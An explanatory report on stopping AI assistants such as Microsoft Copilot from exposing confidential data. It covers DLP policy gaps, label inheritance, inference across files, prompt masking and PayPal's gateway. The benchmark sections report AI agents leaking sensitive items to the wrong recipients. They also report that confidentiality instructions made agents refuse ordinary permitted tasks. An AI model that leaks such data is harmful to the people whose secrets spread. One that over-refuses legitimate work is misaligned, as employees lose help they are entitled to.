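Microsoft's main tool for excluding files is a label-based Purview policy. Policies of this type failed for some emails during fault CW1226324. Other rules inspect the prompt. If it contains text that matches a chosen pattern, such as a card number, Copilot either doesn't answer or answers without searching the web.

The protection for labelled items has some gaps. According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, it doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. Copilot could therefore still use a labelled invitation to a meeting about closing the Leeds office. The documentation also says that files are protected only in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft has since extended this. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced coverage of Word, Excel and PowerPoint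 files wherever they are stored, including on a laptop, and a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026) listed the change as launched by 17 July.

A new policy also takes time to work. Microsoft allows up to four hours for changes to reach Copilot, but some newer rules took much longer in Tony Redmond's tests (Redmond, 2026, *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*). Word, Excel and PowerPoint check a file's label when someone opens it, so if an employee adds a label while working on a document, Copilot can continue to use the document until someone reopens it.

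Administrators can at least simulate a policy before enforcing it. The first preview had no simulation mode, alerts or audit records, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) noted that this made it very hard to know when the policy had blocked something.

Another rule, still in preview, keeps email from outside the company out of Copilot's answers, mainly to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Asböck (2026) explains in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that the rule is off by default and checks only the sender's domain, not the text. A company buying Larkspur might hesitate to use the rule for the deal team, because Copilot would leave messages from Larkspur's advisers out of its summaries.

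The administrator can choose which employees that rule covers. The same choice matters for label-based policies, because one that covered everyone would also stop HR staff from using Copilot on the salary files they work with every day.

### Titles, messages and uploads

Microsoft announced in 2025 that the policy would prevent Copilot from "even mentioning" labelled files, but according to its later documentation, the files can still appear in citations. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, a tutorial for administrators, lists citations and titles among the things that still leak. A title such as "Leeds closure, staff leaving in June" gives away the secret by itself, so a company that relies on this control should give its most sensitive files names that don't reveal their contents.

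When a policy blocks a file, Copilot displays a notice that it left out some relevant content because of the organisation's rules. Companies can now replace the link in that notice with one to their own guidance (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). The notice is useful to someone in HR who wonders why an answer is so thin, but it could also reveal that a restricted file exists. Suppose an employee asks whether the Leeds office is closing, then asks the same about York. If only the Leeds question produces the notice, the employee has reason to suspect that there is a restricted file about Leeds.

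Copilot's DLP rules also check only the text a user types, not the contents of files uploaded with a prompt. This gap matters less for leaks between colleagues, because the person uploading a file already has it.

### Labels on files that Copilot creates

Since 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label found in their source material. If Copilot can't apply the label, it notifies the user, according to Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026).

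In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) tested this with invented documents about an acquisition called Project Atlas. Without mentioning labels, Kusenberg asked Copilot to turn a conversation about the deal into a Word report, and the report was labelled "Highly Confidential". Copilot also said in its reply that the report had kept its classification, but a model had written that statement, so Kusenberg relied instead on the label Word displayed when the report was open.

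In 2024, before the July release, Copilot in Word could already apply a source file's label to a new draft. Kusenberg warns against assuming that every agent and file type now behaves the same way.

Inheritance, which Kusenberg calls "classification by provenance", means that Copilot labels new text based on its sources rather than its content. If a harmless list of meeting dates comes partly from the Larkspur board memo, the list gets the memo's label, and a DLP policy may then stop Copilot from reading it. A summary of the salary spreadsheet inherits no label because the spreadsheet is unlabelled.

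### Sensitive files without a label

Missing labels matter more with an assistant because it needs to find only one unprotected copy. Suppose staff correctly label 80% of confidential files, and Dana's salary appears in three of them. If the labels are independent, the chance that all three are labelled is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so there is about an even chance that Copilot could find an unlabelled copy. The real risk may be lower, since the same careful person may have saved all three.

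Automatic labelling can help with old files. Microsoft's Ignite conference post *information protection and governance* reports that Purview can now label up to 500,000 files a day for each customer, compared with 100,000 before. A company with 20 million files to label would need at least 40 days instead of 200.

Microsoft also plans to let DLP policies act on content without a label. From January 2027, a preview will stop Copilot from using files if Purview detects sensitive data in them, and will also check files that users attach or link to in prompts. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reports a similar plan for Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, also estimated for January. That control covers files and emails that Purview has already classified. Purview normally classifies a file when somebody creates, opens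 or shares it, so it may never have examined an old one. Microsoft intends to address this with repeated scans of existing files.

The new control will probably protect payment and personal data better than layoff plans. Microsoft's examples are card numbers, bank routing numbers and personal identification numbers, all of which have a known format. A memo about closing the Leeds office may contain none of them. An administrator could write a custom pattern for "band 7" or "Leeds closure", but it would cause the same false alarms as other keyword rules.

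Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), a blog review of the announcements, predicts that the control will make companies less dependent on complete labelling. It also advises them to retest their policies, because Microsoft's simultaneous changes to its built-in patterns could cause unexpected blocks or gaps.

### Why one secrecy score doesn't work

Labels such as "Confidential" and "Highly Confidential" rank information by how secret it is. Under contextual integrity, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the whole flow, including the recipient and the purpose. A ranking can't capture this, as a small example shows.

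A company can't enforce some access rules by giving every fact a secrecy score and every employee a clearance level. Under this system, the assistant may reveal a fact only if the employee's clearance is at least as high as the fact's score. Suppose an HR officer may see Dana's medical note but not the Larkspur price limit, while a banker on the deal may see the limit but not the note. The HR officer's permissions require the limit to have a higher score than the note, and the banker's require the opposite, so no choice of scores and clearances works for both.

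Separate access lists for HR files and deal files solve that problem. They don't determine what someone with access may pass on:

| Sender and recipient | Purpose | Is it proper to include 182k? |
|---|---|---|
| HR officer to payroll clerk | Pay Dana in March | Yes |
| Manager to Dana | Confirm the raise | Yes |
| Manager to Dana's team | Announce the promotion | No |
| Manager to finance | Request next year's budget | Perhaps, if a total for the team wouldn't do |

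The last three rows differ only in the recipient and the purpose. In all three, the manager has access to the salary, and the figure is equally secret.

An assistant often already has some of this information, such as the identity of the person who signed in or the addresses on an email. The purpose is harder to determine because the software has to infer it from the request, and a user can misstate it. Contextual integrity identifies the facts that matter in deciding what is proper in cases like the budget request, but the company still has to make that decision, and its managers may disagree.

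### CI-Work: leaving the right things out

*CI-Work*, whose authors mostly work at Microsoft, tests whether agents can make these distinctions. Fu and colleagues built 125 simulated office tasks, each normally with four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get.

The results use three measures. Leakage is the share of sensitive items that the agent discloses, and violation is the share of tasks in which it discloses at least one. Conveyance is the share of necessary items that reach the recipient.

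| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it conveyed only about half of the information recipients needed. A low leak rate alone doesn't make an agent useful, since an agent that sent blank emails would leak nothing. Models that conveyed more tended to leak more, but the correlation was moderate, at about 0.4. GPT-4o conveyed ten percentage points more of the necessary information than DeepSeek-V3 with the same violation rate, so an agent can become more useful without leaking more.

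When GPT-5 leaked, it often leaked more than one item. It leaked 11.2% of the sensitive items overall, an average of about 0.45 of the four items in each task. Only 27.8% of tasks had any leak, so those tasks averaged 0.45 ÷ 0.278, or about 1.6 leaked items each. A reviewer who finds one secret in a draft therefore has reason to look for another.

Agents leaked more when writing to superiors than to junior staff, and generally less when writing to outsiders than to people inside the company. GPT-5 had violations in 42% of tasks addressed to peers and 17% of those addressed to external parties. Each figure comes from only about 25 tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the general pattern suggests that models are less cautious with colleagues than with outsiders, which is a problem when an assistant has to keep Dana's salary from the team.

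The absolute rates also depend on GPT-5.2, which helped create the tasks and judged the results. Its judgements matched those of people in 83% to 91% of cases. If it wrongly counted 5% of withheld items as leaked, and each task had four sensitive items, about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) of tasks with no leaks would appear to contain one. The same error would affect every model, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single violation rate.

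Fu and colleagues found that larger models and more reasoning did not solve the problem, and that larger models sometimes leaked more. Users' instructions could also unintentionally lead agents to leak more sensitive items while conveying fewer necessary ones.

### CRMArena-Pro: refusing to answer

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with direct requests for confidential information. Researchers at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, filled two test versions of that software with synthetic data, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. The benchmark has 3,800 queries about ordinary work, such as assigning a customer's case to the right queue, and 480 that test confidentiality.

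The correct response to every confidentiality query is to refuse. The queries fall into three groups. Some ask for another customer's details, such as a phone number or an order. Others ask for internal measurements, such as an analysis of how long sales take. The rest ask for company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing strategy.

All the models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost no awareness of confidentiality by default. An explicit instruction to protect confidential information improved their behaviour but often reduced the number of ordinary tasks they completed. Completion rates were already low, with leading agents succeeding in about 58% of tasks when they had all the information at once and about 35% when they had to ask the user for it.

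This drawback is understandable, because some of the forbidden requests match ordinary tasks. An employee is allowed to ask how long sales take even though a customer isn't. If an instruction protects "internal data" without stating who is asking, an agent that follows it strictly will refuse the employee too. A better instruction would include the person's role, which the company's sign-in system can supply.

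The agents may have disclosed the information less often than "near-zero awareness" suggests, because GPT-4o, the language model that graded them, gave credit only if an agent refused or otherwise recognised that the information was confidential. An agent that searched for a customer's order, failed to find it and replied that there was no such order would earn no credit, although it had leaked nothing.

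### Do newer models keep secrets better?

The near-zero result doesn't hold in *CI-Work*, where GPT-5 withheld almost 89% of the sensitive items. This isn't good evidence that newer models withhold more, because GPT-4o, one of the models that scored near zero in *CRMArena-Pro*, withheld 91% in *CI-Work*. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tests. Leaving an irrelevant salary out of an email is easier than refusing a direct request for it, because a good summary leaves out irrelevant material anyway.

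In *CI-Work*, GPT-5 leaked slightly more than GPT-4o but also conveyed more of the information recipients needed. Neither benchmark covers models released after April 2026, so a company using a newer model would have to run its own test.

GPT-5's violation rate would be too high for an agent working without another check. If an agent sent 200 messages a week and one in ten drew on material the recipient shouldn't see, five or six of those 20 messages would contain a leak at GPT-5's rate. Restricting the agent's access is safer than instructing it to be discreet, because it can't leak a file it was never able to read, but the instruction is easy to add and still worth including.

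### Secrets that no file states

An answer that draws on several files can also reveal a secret that none of them contains on its own. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that Copilot can combine several sources in one response and so expose sensitive data in ways that DLP for separate channels, such as email, doesn't cover.

A person's pay is easy to infer from averages. Suppose a budget gives the average salary of Dana's five-person team as 150k. A second report leaves out the team's only band 7 employee, who is Dana, and gives the average for the other four as 142k. The totals are 750k and 568k, so Dana earns the difference, 182k. Neither report lists anyone's salary, and both may be open to the whole department for good reasons.

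The Leeds closure requires more guesswork. Suppose an employee starts with a 2% suspicion that the office will close, which is odds of 1 to 49. The assistant then finds three ordinary facts in three files, and each is more likely if the office is closing:

| Fact | How many times likelier if Leeds is closing | Chance of closure from this fact alone |
|---|---|---|
| The company hasn't renewed the lease | 6 | 11% |
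| IT has cancelled an order for new laptops | 5 | 9% |
| HR has withdrawn the local job adverts | 4 | 8% |

Together, the three facts multiply the odds by 6 × 5 × 4 = 120, to 120 to 49, or a 71% chance that the office will close. This assumes the facts are independent. If a general spending freeze explains both the laptops and the job adverts, the real chance is lower. Still, an employee who asks "What is changing at Leeds this summer?" could get all three facts in one paragraph.

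Permissions don't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to open every file. Labels may not prevent it either, because Copilot gives a generated file the highest label among its sources. Three "Internal" files therefore produce an "Internal" summary, even if the combination deserves "Highly Confidential". *CI-Work* scores each item separately, so it would also miss such a leak if the recipient was allowed to have each item the agent disclosed.

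A check on the finished answer has a better chance. It could recognise "Dana earns 182k" as a salary even though no source contains that figure. The Purview rules in Microsoft's Copilot documentation examine labels, prompts and email senders, so a company would need something else to check answers. Even then, the assistant might give both averages, and the colleague could do the subtraction. Blocking the averages would prevent that, but it would also stop a manager from comparing the team's pay with the budget.

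## What should happen when a prompt is flagged, and where should the check run?

Software that flags a prompt can do anything from quietly recording it to refusing to send it. The best choice depends largely on whether the assistant needs the secret to do the job. An assistant can help an engineer with an error log without seeing the password in it, but it can't explain a $41 price limit without seeing the amount.

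### Seven responses

The table assumes that each prompt is being sent to an outside assistant and that the manager in the Dana example wants a letter confirming the raise.

| Response | Dana's raise | Larkspur price limit | Log with a live password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | The provider gets the salary | The provider gets the limit | An administrator can still change the password |
| Warn | The manager can take out the name | The banker can only cancel or send it anyway | The engineer can delete one line |
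| Ask for a reason | Discourages careless use | Discourages careless use | Little use, since there is rarely a good reason |
| Redact | The letter has gaps to fill in by hand | The task fails | Works |
| Replace and restore | Works for a simple letter | Risky | Works |
| Send to an internal model | Works | Works, if the model is good enough | Works, but is more than the problem needs |
| Block | The manager writes the letter unaided | The banker writes the summary unaided | Stops useful work because of one line |

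Logging alone is enough only for secrets the company can cancel, and only if somebody reads the alert quickly. Asking users for a reason can also put another secret in the security log. For example, a manager who types "Dana is replacing Tom, who doesn't know yet" records Tom's departure there.

### When masking ruins the task

Masking the figure changes the Larkspur prompt to "Summarise why we would go to [AMOUNT] a share for Larkspur but no higher." The assistant can't explain why an unknown amount is the limit, so the banker doesn't get the summary they need. The masked prompt also still reveals that "we" are planning a bid for Larkspur, which is much of the secret.

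The engineer loses almost nothing when the password is masked, unless the password itself causes the fault, as when an "@" in it breaks a database address. A stand-in with the same kinds of characters would preserve that clue.

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt filter that treats a sensitive value according to how the assistant needs to use it. If only the format matters, as with a card number, the filter encrypts the value into another of the same format. If the answer depends on the value, as with an age or salary, the filter adds random noise, so that the assistant receives a number close to the real one. A retirement plan for someone aged 51, for example, should be much the same as one for someone aged 50. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o's German translations of filtered prompts scored almost the same as its translations of the originals.

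Adding noise doesn't work for the price limit because it only guarantees that values close together are hard to tell apart. For values *d* dollars apart, any noisy figure is at most e^(εd) times likelier under one than under the other, where ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.5, the maximum factor is 1.6 for limits of $41 and $42, but 148 for $41 and $51. Someone who sees the noisy figure therefore can't be sure of the exact dollar but may well be able to rule out $51. This protects an age well, but a seller who learns that the limit is around $41 already knows most of what matters in the negotiation.

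### Stand-ins, and how restoring them can fail

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes software that replaces personal details with realistic false ones on the user's own device. "Sarah Mitchell" might become "Ashley Wise", and the software restores the real name when the reply arrives. It keeps a copy of the conversation with real names for the user and one with false names for the provider, so follow-up questions don't send the original details.

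Prompts with stand-ins scored 94.85% for similarity to the originals, compared with 81.59% for prompts with placeholders such as "[PERSON]". The score measures how much of the prompt's meaning survives, not the quality of the answer. Jathanna also asked a language model to recover the hidden details. It recovered three of 196 from the prompts with placeholders and none from those with stand-ins. The test doesn't show that stand-ins are safer, because recovering none of 196 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which is also the rate observed for placeholders.

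Restoration can fail when the assistant rephrases a name. If it shortens the stand-in "Jonathon Reed" to "Reed", the software may not recognise it and may leave it in the reply. Jathanna saw no such failures in testing but expects they could occur in real use.

Calculations are a more serious problem. Suppose the software changes $41 to $57, and the banker asks how far the limit is above Larkspur's share price of $31.50. The assistant correctly answers that $57 is an 81% premium. The software then changes $57 back to $41 but leaves the 81%, which should now be 30%. The banker may miss the error because the reply looks complete, whereas a masked figure would leave a visible gap.

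Stand-ins work better for Dana's letter, which needs a name in the right places but no arithmetic. But a false name gives little protection if the prompt also includes "the only band 7 engineer in Leeds".

### Keeping the prompt inside the company

If the company has a good enough internal model, that is the best option for the Larkspur prompt because it can receive the real $41. *PRISM* (2025) proposes sending harmless prompts to a cloud model and keeping highly sensitive ones on a local model. For prompts in between, the cloud model receives a disguised version and drafts an outline, which the local model then completes.

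*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) points out that when a prompt's sensitivity determines which model receives it, the choice of model is a sign that the prompt is sensitive. It also cites research in which an observer of encrypted traffic could identify which model had answered. An administrator who can't read a banker's prompts might still notice that they have all started going to the internal model and guess that a deal is under way. The company could avoid this by sending all of the deal team's prompts to the internal model, including routine ones.

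### PayPal's gateway

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, by PayPal engineers, gives the most detailed account of how a working company has made these choices. It describes PayPal's Cosmos gateway, which in September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses. The gateway handled millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day, across more than 100 models.

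A request passes through the gateway in this order:

1. The gateway identifies the person or application and checks which models they may use.
2. If the use case requires DLP, pattern rules and a detection model inspect the prompt. Both run on PayPal's own systems.
3. Depending on the policy for that use case, the gateway blocks a prompt with sensitive content, masks the sensitive parts or replaces them with stand-ins of the same format.
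4. It translates the request into the provider's format and sends it.
5. If it used stand-ins, it puts the original values back into the reply. It holds those originals only for the duration of the request.

PayPal's engineers also note that masking can ruin a task, such as when a model has to apply a rule about age but can't see the date of birth. They prefer to replace sensitive data in conversations with stand-ins. If the DLP check fails, the gateway doesn't send the prompt, but a failure in the system that collects usage statistics doesn't block anything. Holding back the prompt is safer for the data, but it means a fault in the detector also interrupts work.

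The gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and at most 11 milliseconds to 99% of requests, at up to about 2,260 requests a second. Those figures come from a test with a simulated provider and cover tasks such as checking identity and rewriting the request. They don't include DLP or restoring the original values in replies. Restoration probably adds a noticeable delay, because assistants send their answers in small pieces and a stand-in may be split between two of them.

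The engineers state that DLP "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing that no sensitive value is ever sent", and that it doesn't replace contracts with providers or decisions about which data each application may use. They give no error rates for the detector. The policy covers personal and payment data, so it might well miss the Larkspur prompt. PayPal applies DLP only where a use case requires it, so the 200 billion tokens don't measure how much text it inspects.

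The design therefore shows that a large company can run this kind of check inside its own boundary, but it doesn't show how well the check works. The engineers acknowledge that the design also concentrates risk, because the gateway manages the credentials for every provider.

### Who receives the text during the check?

When a company uses an outside service to check whether a prompt is safe to send, the check itself sends the prompt outside the company. Jathanna makes this objection to cloud services that detect personal data, and Dobrovolskyi made it about documents. In the earlier example of 100 confidential prompts a week and a detector that catches 90, an outside checker would receive all 100 in order to keep 90 from the AI provider.

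That may still be worthwhile if the checking firm has a stricter contract than the AI provider, or if the company already sends all its web traffic through that firm. Cloudflare, for example, runs its detection models on its own network, so prompts don't go to another vendor. It encrypts the logged prompts and replies so that only the customer can decrypt them. This protects the log, but Cloudflare's software still has to process the readable text to classify it.

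| Where the check runs | Who else receives the text | Reported delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's device | Nobody | 26 milliseconds (Jathanna) | Has to use a small model |
| Company gateway | The company's own servers | PayPal gives none for DLP | Misses anything that doesn't pass through it |
| Security vendor's cloud | The vendor | Typically under a second (Cloudflare) | The vendor receives even the prompts it blocks |

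Small models can be good enough for some purposes. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that finds personal details and lets the user replace them or make them vaguer. Twelve people tried it with both GPT-4o and a small model that can run on an ordinary computer. GPT-4o found more personal details, but the participants rated the two versions about equally, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to what a detector misses.

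Detecting deal terms requires a list of the company's unannounced deals, and copying that list to every laptop would spread the secrets it is meant to protect. A gateway can keep the list in one place. A sensible division is to check for passwords and card numbers on the device and for deal terms at the gateway.

### Do people heed warnings?

The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), in which ten computer science students did office-style tasks in a copy of ChatGPT without being told that the study was about privacy. The first session had no warnings, and nobody anonymised anything. In the second, when students tried to send personal details, a panel let them remove each one, replace it with a fake or generalise it. Three students anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised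 some of it, and two sent the flagged details unchanged.

By design, the panel did not flag some sensitive details, including bank account and insurance numbers. Only one student looked for these and removed them. Four others noticed such details or suspected there were more, but did nothing. A warning system that misses deal terms might therefore make people less careful about sending them.

One student avoided using false names because changing them back afterwards was extra work, which is a reason to restore the real names automatically. Another stopped anonymising after opting out of model training.

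The study is small, and every student had the warnings in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. It also can't show whether people still read warnings after a month of false alarms.

### Do blocks push people to personal accounts?

Many security managers think that banning AI tools leads employees to hide their use. In *Everyone’s using AI at work. Here’s how companies can keep data safe* (Goldman, 2025), Brooke Johnson of the software firm Ivanti says that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it from management, and that bans make employees better at hiding it. But people may hide their use for other reasons, such as not wanting to seem replaceable.

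The overall trend doesn't support the claim. According to SecurityBrief UK, Netskope found that the share of organisations blocking at least one AI application rose from 80% to 90% in a year. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports from the same research that reliance on personal accounts fell over that period, though such accounts remained common. Many employers were also buying approved assistants, so the fall doesn't show that blocks are harmless. Neither Ivanti nor Netskope reports what the same employees did before and after a block.

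The choice between warning and blocking depends heavily on how many leaks each prevents and how much time each wastes on false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 90 prompts, of which 30 are confidential. If senders are only warned, they stop in 18 of the 30 cases, and each false alarm wastes one minute. If the prompts are blocked, all 30 leaks are prevented, but each false alarm wastes 20 minutes.

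| | Leaks prevented | Time lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | 18 | 1 hour |
| Block | 30 | 20 hours |

On these invented figures, blocking prevents 12 more leaks than warning but takes 19 more hours, or about 95 minutes per extra leak prevented. That is worth it to protect a takeover price, but too long for a draft agenda. If 12 of the 30 blocked employees paste the same text into a personal account, though, blocking prevents no more leaks than warning does. Fewer employees should do this if the block offers them an approved internal model instead.

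Strict rules can also discourage harmless use. Jacob DePriest, head of security at the password manager 1Password, told Goldman that the wording of the company's AI policy had made many employees too cautious.

### Companies that postponed Copilot

Some companies have avoided the problem by not introducing the assistant. According to CoreView's *66 percent of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (July 2026), two-thirds of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear it would expose confidential files in SharePoint. The figure was 73% among senior executives and 60% among managers.

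CoreView surveyed 279 people who make decisions about IT, security or infrastructure at organisations using Microsoft 365, and 86% of them were in the United States. CoreView sells software for controlling access to SharePoint files, and its chief executive promotes that product in the announcement. The headline figure also combines delays with cancellations, so a company that spent a month fixing its permissions counts the same as one that cancelled.

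A second figure is ambiguous. CoreView reports that 73% are concerned that AI is already revealing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, instead says that 73% of delaying organisations gave this kind of exposure as their reason.

The survey is reasonable evidence that oversharing worries the people who manage these systems, but it doesn't reliably show how many companies have gone without Copilot. Delaying Copilot helps only if the company uses the time to fix its permissions. But in the same survey, 63% said they postpone or limit reviews of who can open what because the reviews take too long.

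### Monitoring employees

A detector that inspects all prompts also monitors the people who write them. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, warned in a 2017 opinion that a false alarm from email DLP could lead to someone reading an employee's legitimate or personal messages. It recommended that employers make the detection rules fully transparent to employees and warn the sender before a flagged message is sent, so that the sender can cancel it.

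The opinion predates AI assistants and isn't binding, but its advice is easy to apply to them. It favours blocking forbidden websites over continuously monitoring all communications, and recording details only when the software detects an incident. A company following it would warn the manager about the Dana prompt without keeping a copy of everything else the manager typed. The company could also explain its categories to staff without publishing the list of protected deal names.

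In Germany, employers may also need the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. Simmons & Simmons' *ChatGPT as a work tool* explains that this requirement applies to technology that can monitor staff, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) confirms that the requirement can cover AI systems.

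Freshfields reports that the Hamburg labour court found the works council had no such right when employees used ChatGPT in a browser through private accounts, because the employer received no data about their use. Moving those employees to a company gateway that logs their prompts would give the company more control over its secrets, and would probably also give the works council a say.

### When employees discuss their own pay

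Suppose Dana types, "I've just moved to band 7 at 182k. Help me ask the rest of the team what they earn." This prompt concerns the same person, band and salary as the manager's, and a crude pay filter would block both. But in the United States, Dana may have a legal right to discuss pay with coworkers.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the law that protects employees' right to discuss pay. According to its page *Your Right to Discuss Wages*, covered employees may discuss pay with co-workers, including in writing, and employers may not punish them for doing so, put these conversations under surveillance or require permission to have them. Under the same guidance, employers may have rules against unauthorised use of their equipment, though some of those rules could be unlawful. The NLRB's general counsel published the guidance, but the Board has not approved it.

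The right has practical force. In May 2026, a federal appeals court partly enforced an NLRB order against Vermont Information Processing, a software company (NLRB, 2026). The NLRB had found that the company broke the law by dismissing an employee who created a spreadsheet for sharing salaries, and three others who commented on that dismissal in chats.

Company policies can be unlawful even if they don't mention pay. Under *Stericycle*, a 2023 decision, the Board presumes a rule unlawful if an employee could reasonably interpret it as coercive. Thompson Coburn (2026) described the decision in April as still good law. Enforcement may be lighter than this standard suggests. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026) reports that the general counsel told staff in February to concentrate on obvious violations.

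Employers can still protect real business secrets. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* describes an NLRB advice memo about an employee whose social media post on working conditions included a password-protected link to confidential business discussions. The memo found the employer's confidentiality policy lawful and gave the employer's secrets more weight than the employee's interest in sharing the link.

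None of these cases involved an AI filter, and it isn't obvious that prompting an assistant counts as talking with a co-worker. But using an assistant to draft a message to co-workers is close enough that a company should be careful, especially if an alert about Dana's prompt would go to Dana's manager. Using exact matching to block copied payroll rows carries much less of this risk than flagging any mention of salary.
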